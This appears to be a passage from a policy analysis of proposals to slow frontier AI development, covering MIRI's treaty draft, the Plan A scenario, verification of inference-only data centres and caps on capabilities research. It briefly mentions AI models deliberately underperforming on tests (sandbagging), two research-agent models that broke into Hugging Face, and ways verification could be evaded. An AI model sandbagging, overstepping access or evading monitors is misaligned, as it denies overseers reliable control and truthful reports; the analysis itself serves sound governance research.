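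The pace of algorithmic progress matters much more than the choice between 16 and 64 chips. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest runs of late 2025. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after a little over six years, a year's work on those chips would match such a run, setting aside their limited memory. Sixty-four chips would reach that point only about 15 months sooner. Even 64 chips would therefore still be far from the frontier if the draft's restrictions on research hold, but 16 could soon be too many if they fail.

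A low limit also affects many more people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues think governments can find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect trouble finding those with fewer than 100. The main text allows 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years, according to an appendix. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. Large numbers of hidden chips may be a more serious gap. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

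### What may still run

Under the draft, people could keep using any model that predates the agreement, whatever its size, and any new model trained within the limits. The draft does not limit the number of customers or how much compute a model may use for one task, so companies could still substitute inference for training.

Nobody would routinely check what runs on a cluster below the limit. The operator of a cluster above the limit must accept continuous "chip-use verification", which the draft defines as methods that give "insight into what activities are being run on particular computer chips". These methods could include on-site inspections, power measurements and re-running work that the operator has declared. The technical body may also slow the chips or the links between them, so that the chips can serve a model but not train one. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain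 privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The checks have to be continuous because a serving cluster can be used to break the rules quickly. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, which monthly visits could easily miss. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country seeking to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they think monitoring can work and the services are valuable.

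### A training cap that works like a licence

On paper, this is a cap on training that leaves inference free. An operator needs no permission for each customer or job, and the authors give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of legitimate use. But anyone with a covered cluster would need permission for much else:

- They have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval.
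- They can't destroy broken chips without supervision.
- They can sell chips only with authorisation, and normally not to countries outside the agreement.

The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with room for replacements and "modest expansion". If demand for AI grew faster than that, the limit would restrict inference too.

The rule for doubtful cases is the best reason to call the agreement a licence. If the technical body can't be sufficiently sure that a group of chips is not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The chips may run only while the inspectors are satisfied, which is close to how a nuclear plant operates, whereas a simple cap on training would let them run until somebody found a violation. The authors compare the arrangement to the inspections that countries without nuclear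 weapons accept in return for nuclear materials.

A ban on large training runs probably needs monitoring of this kind as long as the same chips can do both training and inference. But the amount of inference that remains available then depends on how well the monitoring works. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure to monitor remotely. They expect secure mechanisms built into the chips to take another two to five years to develop, and until then a data centre would need inspectors on site or have to shut down. If governments signed before enough inspectors were ready, customers could lose the services that the agreement is supposed to protect.

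The case for allowing inference also depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. They argue that once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. That would be far harder, because inspectors would have to check both that nobody was training a new model and that nobody was using an old one for forbidden research.

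An agreement signed now would exempt the models that companies already use as research agents, including the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. By the proposal's reasoning, governments might have to restrict, from the first day, what the strongest of these models may do.

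## Data centres restricted to inference, and how an inspector could check

The MIRI draft requires continuous checks on large clusters but leaves the choice of methods to its technical body. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what the checks might involve. Under its proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would refit data centres so that the machines could run approved models but not train new ones. Training would resume later under supervision. The authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the group that would exempt only external inference from limits on compute.

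### Plan A and its timetable

*AI 2040* is a scenario, a year-by-year story of what might happen if governments followed the plan. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation and doesn't expect events to go this way. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. With one, the timetable is roughly:

- 2029: The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
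- Early 2030s: Companies train more capable models in monitored data centres. A ceiling limits what the models can do, and both countries raise it at the same time.
- Mid-2030s: The two countries stop raising the ceiling once models match the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
- 2040: Governments give AIs they have come to trust the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after.

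Lui notes that the plan would develop checks on inference before checks on training. The restriction to inference is therefore an early, temporary stage that gives governments time to learn how to supervise training.

The plan would also require AI companies to make their research public, so an inspector would have fewer secrets to protect. Each country would be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed, which is supposed to make cheating pointless.

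### Finding the chips

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author helped write the scenario, explains how the two governments would bring nearly all chips under inspection. They would order the few designers and manufacturers of AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would look for existing chips by searching for large data centres, which are hard to hide, and by following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. They would then move the chips to licensed sites, called whitesites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's machines.

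The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips this way. At the optimistic end of its range, only 0.1% of the world's compute would stay unmonitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. On that count, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If each performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in ten days. If only 0.1% were missing, or about 20,000 chips, the same run would take almost five months.

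The 98.5% target is far beyond what researchers have managed with public information. Epoch AI has identified the sites of 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 78% to the companies that own them, but an inspector would also need to know which buildings they are in. Governments could add customs files, electricity records and the power to demand answers, and would surely do much better. They could also use satellites, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

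Plan A allows for some failure. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The plan is meant to finish before then. But the calculation depends on how quickly training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, then after just under four years 1.5% of today's chips could do as much training as all of them can now.

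Readers raised this problem when the AI Futures Project announced the scenario. One argued that limits on data centres would not stop researchers from finding a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on sharing such research. Another objected that the plan already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Open research helps the public judge those risks, but it is also available to a hidden project.

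### What traffic shows

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can learn a good deal about how the chips are used without looking at anyone's data. Lennart Heim and co-authors argued in 2024 that cloud providers can tell training from inference by the number of chips a customer uses, how long the job lasts and how much traffic passes between machines. A large pretraining run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while inference load rises and falls with customer demand. These signs are better for detecting pretraining than for detecting a reinforcement learning run like Beam's, in which about four fifths of the GPUs generated text.

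Researchers have since begun to test such signs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) classify jobs from telemetry, the readings that machines report about their own operation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, looked at network traffic alone. They began with an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A training cluster holds many copies of the model, which have to combine their results before every update. At two bytes per parameter, each copy sends 1.34 terabytes and receives as much again about every ten seconds:

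2 × 1.34 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 270 gigabytes per second

When the same model serves customers, the copies have nothing to tell one another, and only text has to go in and out. For a group of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, the traffic is

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second

By this estimate, training needs almost 200,000 times as much traffic as inference.

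Sarbakysh and Moskvin then measured the traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each and chose one megabyte per second as the limit that would separate training from inference.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines | Position relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second | Above |
| Training a smaller model that uses only some of its parameters per token | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second | Above |
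| Training by a method designed to communicate less | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second | Above |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second | Below |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second | Below |
| Generating short videos | Under 1 megabyte per second | Below |

All six workloads fell on the correct side of the limit. The only false alarm came when a machine loaded a model before serving it, because the weights have to travel over the same network. Generating images came fairly close to the limit, so a site that produces a lot of them might need a higher one.

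A test of six workloads on four GPUs is too small to give an error rate for a real data centre. Production systems spread one model over dozens of GPUs, and much of a laboratory's computing goes into experiments that may look like neither a long training run nor a chatbot. But the gap between training and inference in this test was large enough to set a limit well away from both.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a team could install this kind of traffic monitoring with a couple of person-weeks of work and no new equipment. It records only how much data moves, not its contents. Their version is software on the company's own machines, so it depends on the company's honesty. It could support a voluntary promise today, but two rival governments would need hardware that neither could tamper with. An inspector also couldn't tell one model from another by traffic volume, and so couldn't confirm that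 a site was running only approved models.

### Limits on the links between machines

The same difference in traffic lets an inspector restrict a data centre as well as observe it. Large data centres keep their chips in racks, cabinets whose chips work closely together, and connect the racks with two networks. The back-end network is very fast and carries the exchanges that training needs, while the front-end network carries prompts, answers and the occasional new model. Plan A would physically remove the back-end network and cap the traffic on the front-end one.

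Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. Serving DeepSeek-R1 at the rate in the estimate above takes 1.4 megabytes per second, so customers would notice no difference. In ordinary training, a rack would need 37 hours to send the 1.34 terabytes required at every step. A training run takes many thousands of steps, so nobody could finish one this way.

This cap would barely affect customers, but it would take some engineering. The serving software must keep the record of each conversation inside one rack, because those records can be large. Loading models is a bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and would need almost 19 hours to enter a rack at 10 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a separate route for weights, in which a server the inspector trusts checks that they belong to an approved model and then passes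 them on at full speed.

Sites that had removed their fast back-end network would also need to reinstall it before training could resume, which Plan A expects to happen under supervision in the early 2030s. A government could keep some sites intact but switched off until then, or pay to install the network twice.

Besides the software test on four GPUs, the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that uses separate network processors to limit traffic between the trays of a rack. No public test covers a full-size data centre. The method's main weakness is that it separates reinforcement learning from inference less well than it separates pretraining from inference, because reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines.

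### Recomputing a sample of the work

An inspector who wants to know which model a site is running can repeat some of its work. If the same model receives the same prompt under the same conditions, it should produce the same answer. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to collect the evidence for this. A check would go as follows:

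1. A network tap, a device that copies the signals on a cable, sits on every line between the cluster and the outside world.
2. For all the data that passes, the tap computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some records at random, and the company has to produce them. The hashes show whether they are the original records.
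4. A separate computer runs the approved model on each recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.

The company must commit itself to the records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose, so a small sample is enough. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, then

probability of missing every false record = (1 − f)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, an inspector who checks 3,000 records at random has a 5% chance of finding no false ones, whether the site has produced a million answers or a trillion.

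Recomputation works better against reinforcement learning than limits on links do, because the answers would stop matching the approved model's once the company updated the weights. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes a complete system built around such taps, inspectors could also use the same evidence to tell inference from training or to confirm that a company deploys only approved models for permitted uses. The evidence still doesn't show whether an essay was generated for a customer or as training data for a future model.

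The inspector also needs a rule for which programs count as inference. A mathematical result called Rice's theorem implies that no general method can classify every possible program. Plan A avoids the problem with a list of approved models and serving software. Anything not on the list fails the check, whether or not it is training. That makes the inspector's job much easier, but companies often improve their serving software and would need approval each time.

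Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because chips add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary with the load, which changes the rounding and sometimes the next word the model produces. Software can keep the order constant, but it runs somewhat slower. The AI company Thinking Machines reports a loss of speed of about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal one. The computer that repeats the work can be small. With 1% of the site's computing power, it could check one answer in a thousand even if it needed ten times as much computing power for each calculation.

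Secrecy is a harder problem, because the records contain customers' conversations and the approved model may be worth billions of dollars. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the inspector receive only the hashes, while the company feeds the selected records into an isolated evaluation room. The inspector relies on the room's equipment to report the result correctly, and the company relies on it to reveal nothing else. Physical isolation could limit any leak to around a thousand bits per second, and at that rate a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years to leak. Isolation protects ideas much less well, since a clever training method might fit into a few pages.

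Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for such a room. These are mathematical proofs that a calculation was done correctly, and they don't reveal the secret parts of it. They are usually dismissed as too expensive. In one experiment with very small models, proving that a token came from a given model took more than a million times as much computation as generating it. But the inspector needs proofs only for a sample. If the company had to prove one token in a billion, a cost of a million times per token would add

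10^6 ÷ 10^9 = 0.1%

to the site's computation. For long conversations the cost per token may be thousands of times higher, a point on which specialists disagree, and the sample would then have to be much smaller or the proofs much cheaper. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats the proofs as a fallback for when they mature and makes isolated recomputation the first choice.

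Amodo Design and another developer, Ulyssean, have built physical taps. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about tapping the fastest cables inside a cluster. Splitting a beam of light to copy its signal leaves less light for the receiver, and engineers don't yet know whether they would have to amplify the signal. It is also unclear whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. Cankaya wants pilots to start with a demonstration in which engineers refit an existing site for inference only.

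### Clearing memory

Plan A would also have inspectors clear each rack's memory from time to time and reload only approved models. To prove that the memory has been cleared, the inspector's device can fill it with random data and then request all of that data back. If the machine returns every bit, it had no room to keep anything else.

Clearing a rack's memory works best together with a limit on link speed. A rack that can receive 10 megabytes per second takes in at most 864 gigabytes a day, which is less than a full set of weights for a trillion-parameter model, even at one byte per parameter. If inspectors cleared the rack daily, it could never build up much that they had not approved. Clearing is less obviously useful where inspectors already verify everything that leaves a rack, but the plan's designers treat it as a backup in case another check misses something.

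The first practical result came from Amodo Design, which tested the procedure on a rack. Wiping it reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A rack wiped after each day of service would therefore lose half its output, and the inspector would still not know what the unwiped storage contained.

Wiping might be much faster if the rack had no solid-state drives, which hold far more data than the chips' own memory. Amodo's figures suggest that it would then take about 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up 3% of the rack's time, plus the time to reload the model. The inspector could also connect the racks to a few of its own servers and clear one rack at a time over a fast link, perhaps within minutes. Both times are projections, and clearing memory is the least mature of the methods in Plan A.

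### Accounting for everything a site computes

An inspector can recompute samples of the declared work to confirm that it was genuine. To establish that the site did no other work, the inspector must also check that the declared work accounts for all the computation the chips could have done.

The calculation is fairly simple for a model the inspector knows. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example can generate about 280 million tokens a second with a model like DeepSeek-V3. If the records showed only 200 million, the work of almost 29,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about a day.

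Tokens may be missing for innocent reasons, such as low demand at night, broken chips, or long prompts that slow the system. Inspectors can check this against power measurements, because a working chip uses much more electricity than an idle one. If the site's power use was low, the chips were probably idle, but a shortfall at full power needs an explanation. Inspectors could also compare the result with the company's records of how it divides its compute, if auditors had access to them.

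Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal check that doesn't require the inspector to read the program. The company would show that all the site's work breaks down into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. Serving customers fits this pattern. Starting from a fixed model, an inspector can reproduce any answer from about two megabytes of input per million tokens. Reproducing the result of a training run on a trillion tokens would take a million times as much data. The inspector could therefore set generous limits for inference and still exclude large training runs. The method is new, and whether it covers every kind of training is still under discussion.

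Some accounting could take place on or next to the chips. Cankaya and colleagues list secure areas inside processors, small added chips that watch the traffic to memory, and sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering. These would show what a chip is doing more directly than cables do. But both governments would have to trust the chip or the device, and it is hard to build a complicated component that two rivals both trust, so Cankaya and colleagues' own method puts taps on the cables instead.

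### How ready the methods are

Reviews of these methods are fairly hopeful, though they address different questions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack (2025) finds that workable approaches to verifying international agreements exist, and that research and policy work now would lower their cost and ease security concerns. Harack is much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and expects severe political obstacles there. Data centres are easier to verify because they are large and stationary.

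Another group of researchers proposed six layers of verification, so that an agreement would not depend on any single method. One layer is built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The group expects states to be able to verify compliance this way "eventually", but lists research problems they have to solve first. The layers based on people are important for an inference-only site because they are available today and don't depend on any particular method of training.

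Koopmanschap and Barten asked where enforcement would fail first as dangerous training came to need less compute. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided the problem into three parts: controlling the sites that inspectors know about, keeping new chips from going to other sites, and finding hidden chips. They thought the first two would stay manageable, because inspectors monitor each known chip and few factories can make new ones. They thought the search for hidden chips would fail first, because a small site looks much like any other building. They found that existing proposals focus more on the known sites than on the other two parts.

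They are confident about known sites partly because machines that inspectors can't be sure about could be switched off, an option the MIRI draft also includes. That would stop inference as well as any training. Their verdict therefore supports the claim that governments could enforce a halt at known sites, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals and programmers could keep using the machines during the halt.

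Whether an inspector could check that a data centre runs only inference depends on how soon the technology is ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes the people working on it as a small group of engineers. One claim that Amodo wants to make provable, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". According to Astral Codex Ten, monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Scher and colleagues expected secure mechanisms inside chips to take two to five years. The two estimates are compatible because taps and link limits don't require new AI chips.

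The December survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concluded that the tools were not ready to deploy. Its author is not a specialist, but the test results support that conclusion. Until the tools are ready, a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down. Plan A assumes an agreement in 2029, which leaves time to finish the work if somebody pays for full-scale trials soon.

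### Objections to Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that even reliable detection within days may be too slow once AI can rapidly improve itself. A country that broke the agreement might finish before the other side reacted, or save its model and its discoveries before it lost its data centres. Davidson also doubts that inspectors could reach high reliability against an opponent with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses, and proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help find them. The problem would be worse because the plan lets computing capacity grow, and that capacity could be used in a race if the agreement failed.

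The objection applies to some methods more than others. Recomputation checks old records, so how quickly it detects a violation depends on how often the inspector samples them. A traffic alarm can go off within minutes. Physical limits, such as leaving out network cables, work without anyone having to detect a violation first. This is a good argument for making them the main safeguard at an inference-only site and using recomputation to check for violations that remain possible.

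Other critics think the plan is too narrowly technical. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports making AI research public but says the scenario describes only half a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would see what every chip is doing, but it has no procedure for deciding what to do next. The US and Chinese governments would need one whenever they wanted to raise the limit on capabilities or a reading looked suspicious. Officials would have to rely partly on judgement to decide whether 80 million missing tokens a second were a fault in the records or a secret training run, and they might have strong reasons to prefer one answer.

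Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could carry out the plan. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims. Removing a network from a private data centre, or moving its chips to a site open to Chinese auditors, would affect all three. The scenario doesn't address this objection because it assumes that the United States makes good decisions. That assumption is fair for a recommendation, but it means the scenario is not evidence that the refit could happen by any particular date.

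Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes the fear that controls on chips would lead to a surveillance state. It argues that the direct effect would probably be to raise the price of AI chips slightly, perhaps by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, so a 5% rise would cancel less than two months of progress. The estimated price rise is a guess, and it leaves out the effects on privacy, which depend on whether inspectors see hashes or conversations.

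Lui accepts that inference-only checks are useful but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into them. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would need checks on training instead, and so would Plan A once companies resume training, within a few years of its first agreement. Research on supervised training would therefore have to be done alongside work on taps and link limits, even if inspectors would not use the results until later.

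## Quotas on how a company divides its compute

A government could also slow training without stopping it by setting quotas that require each company to use most of its compute to serve customers and only a small part for research. Within the research share, the company could train any model it liked, and nobody would have to remove network cables from its data centres. The AI Futures Project has published two linked proposals of this kind, neither of which needs an agreement with China. In August 2026 it suggested minimum shares for customers and for safety research. In November two of its members, Dean and Larsen, suggested a maximum share for research that makes models more capable, and a way for companies to prove that they comply with it.

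### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In the August proposal's main example, a company has to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% remains for everything else, including training.

For the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples, that means 70,000 for customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for everything else. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months for a 10^26 FLOP training run that takes the whole cluster 29 days. They would also have to handle the company's experiments, rollouts and research agents, so the run would take even longer. The quota would still leave room for smaller runs, since 5,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in 19 days.

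The two minimum shares add up to 95%, so a company with more than 5% of its compute idle could not meet both unless the regulator measured the shares against the compute in use. The example company in Dean and Larsen's later proposal has 7% of its compute idle because of breakdowns, spare machines and new racks not yet in service.

The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to check the shares, with about as much access as a trusted employee. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice if the penalties for cheating were harsh enough.

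The group would have the company publish the code and results of the work done with its safety share, so that auditors don't have to decide which research is really about safety. The group expects that judgement to be very difficult, because most research mixes safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. If a company used its safety share to make its models more capable, it would pay for all the chips and its competitors would get the findings for free.

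Researchers who have to publish everything may also avoid the company's best models and production code, since the details would leak, and their findings may then not apply to the systems that matter. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that little harm would follow if all of it went to capabilities. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, if the auditors approved. The minimum would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability. A company could also meet it by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

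### Why the line runs between the company and its customers

A minimum share for inference would achieve very little if it counted every kind of inference. A company that did only reinforcement learning like Beam's all year would be using 82% of its chips for inference, above 70%, without serving any customers.

The August proposal therefore counts only external inference towards the 70%. Rollouts and coding agents count as research, along with the training updates they support. An auditor no longer has to distinguish rollouts from updates, and only needs to know who received the output. This should be easier, because real customers pay bills and keep their own records.

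However, a company can train on output it has sold to a customer. Suppose an AI company sells access to its model to a firm that supplies training data. The firm has the model attempt a million programming tasks, tests the results and keeps the solutions that work. The AI company then buys these solutions and trains its next model on them. It has used its own chips to generate rollouts for training, but has recorded that use only as service to a customer.

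Two supporting rules are meant to prevent this. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they keep from external inference. The AI Futures Project describes these rules as its best guess. Both would deprive companies of useful data, such as conversations with customers that show where a model fails. The ban on buying AI-generated data would be awkward to apply to firms that hire human experts to write data, because some of those experts will have asked a chatbot for help.

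Stockpiled training data and more efficient inference, the gaps that the group admits in a complete pause, would remain under a quota too.

### The modelled effect on progress

The group estimated the effect of the two minimums with its own forecasting model. It assumed the minimums would start when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone run from 2027 to 2030. The group used the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, as a baseline.

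It also had to assume how much published safety research would help capabilities. It treated the 25% share for safety as equivalent to another 5% devoted to capabilities research, a ratio of one fifth, so the simulated company in effect devotes 10% of its compute to capabilities. If the true ratio were half, the effective share would be 17.5%, and the rule would slow progress much less.

A fixed share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The group considers this a serious flaw, because it wants the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help more with safety research. This pattern is probably to be expected, since a company's 5% of compute runs better research agents each year and so gets more done.

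A regulator could raise the minimums when progress was too fast. The group suggests measuring progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, plus some private tests. To avoid a tighter quota, a company might train its models to do badly on those tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of training to sandbag.

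### A cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's November proposal limits capabilities research directly. It doesn't require a particular share for customers, but the company has to put the compute it frees to some other use, such as serving customers or safety research. Their example shows a company before and after such a change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
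| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows make up the company's capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. The August proposal would forbid training on customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen instead count the compute used to generate those conversations as capabilities work if the company trains on them, even if it paraphrases them first.

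The split is an illustration, not a forecast of demand. It spreads the freed compute over customers, classifiers and other research in proportion, so each grows about 2.7 times. That makes sense for the classifiers, models that check conversations for misuse, because they would have more conversations to check. But it also assumes that customers want 2.7 times as much inference. If they don't, the company has to lower its prices or leave chips unused.

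### From the company's log to a published split

The figures come from the workload database that Dean and Larsen want each company to keep. Each entry would record the chip time, the type of work, who ran the job and when. Entries for inference would also give the number of tokens and usually a full transcript, and those for customers would record whether the output feeds into training. Since each entry describes a workload, a chip that serves customers and generates rollouts at the same time, as under ROSE, could appear in two entries.

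Some entries would link to others. If an engineer starts a research agent and the agent launches 50 experiments, the agent's entry and each experiment's entry would link to each other. This is a good answer to part of the problem with research agents, whose work may leave no trace in any training data. An auditor could follow the links from an agent that seems to be fixing ordinary software to the training experiments it started.

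AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the entries. Capabilities work includes experiments that improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, and say the wording matters little as long as a company can't improve capabilities much through work the definition leaves out. But that condition is almost as hard to check as a definition would be.

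The company also has to add up different kinds of chips, and the choice of conversion rate can greatly change research's measured share. An extreme example is a company that does research on 50,000 H100s and serves customers on 50,000 H20s. If it converts by arithmetic speed, each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, and research takes 87% of its compute. If it converts by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, each H20 counts as 1.19 H100s, and research takes 46%. Whether the company complies with a 50% cap on research therefore depends on the conversion rate. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their rates, but a common rate for all companies would be safer.

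Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its compute split, its methods, any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class were really capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, a single report would include such a project only 45% of the time, but a series of five would 95% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's description.

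Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real penalties. A company could first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to its financial reports or a channel created by a new law. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who is liable for the figures would have staff check them carefully. Executives might still lie, or staff might mislead them, so an outside auditor would verify each disclosure.

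Anthropic has begun to publish such numbers voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to the underlying data, and it expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together. The snapshot is good evidence that a laboratory can produce some kind of split, but much weaker evidence that a company would report accurately under a binding cap, when it would have a reason to distort the numbers.

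### An extra year and a 6% error

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That cap is stricter than the 20% in their example. The estimate holds only if every company near the frontier keeps to the cap and the classification catches most of the research that matters.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, better methods offset the cut in about 16 months. Growth in the company's stock of chips would shorten this delay. Slower discovery of new methods would lengthen it, because experiments need compute. If AI agents had already sped up research enough to improve efficiency tenfold a year, the delay would shrink to about eight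 months. A delay of a year is therefore plausible, but its length depends heavily on how fast research is moving when the cap begins.

Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

They argue that the basic system of logs and disclosures is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they think the audit's error could stay around 6% even under such a cap.

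The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% might really be at 16%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true figure might be 21%, and by the simple calculation above the delay falls from about 16 months to just over 12. A tighter cap requires a more accurate audit. The same error would matter much more under the August proposal, where a reported share of 5% could really be 11%.

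The error can stay small only if the auditor knows about all the company's chips. Lifland divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the visible compute follows the reported split, and that the company has no hidden compute elsewhere. The log helps only with the first. To check for hidden compute, auditors would need records of chip sales, leases and electricity use, and perhaps some of the technical checks designed for Plan A.

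### Cases that are hard to classify

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that companies could not easily evade. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would amount to a cap on total compute. They reject it because it would also limit safety research and the public's access to models. Their more detailed definition makes exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt useful capabilities research.

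It is unclear how to count an evaluation that also guides training. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model for their ability to help with cyberattacks, then uses the results to choose which one to train further. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the tests should count as capabilities work once they help to improve the model. But the log entry would look the same if the company had run the tests only for safety, because the difference is in how it used the results afterwards. Counting every internal evaluation from the start would be the easiest rule to enforce, but each test would then take compute away from research, and a company under a tight cap might test less. A better rule might exempt tests whose results go only to a separate safety team and the auditors.

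Safety work often also makes models more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces the chance that it will do something its user never wanted, but also makes it a better coding agent. The August proposal would let the company do this work within its safety share if it published the results. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. In their example, other research takes up 11% of compute after the change. If half of that turned out to raise capabilities, the total counted toward the cap would rise from 20% to 25.5%, and a company capped at 20% would have to cut something. It would probably cut the safety work before the training run that its revenue depends on. Westover and Sheffield suggest removing the exception for narrow safety work if regulators find it too hard to apply, but that would make this problem worse.

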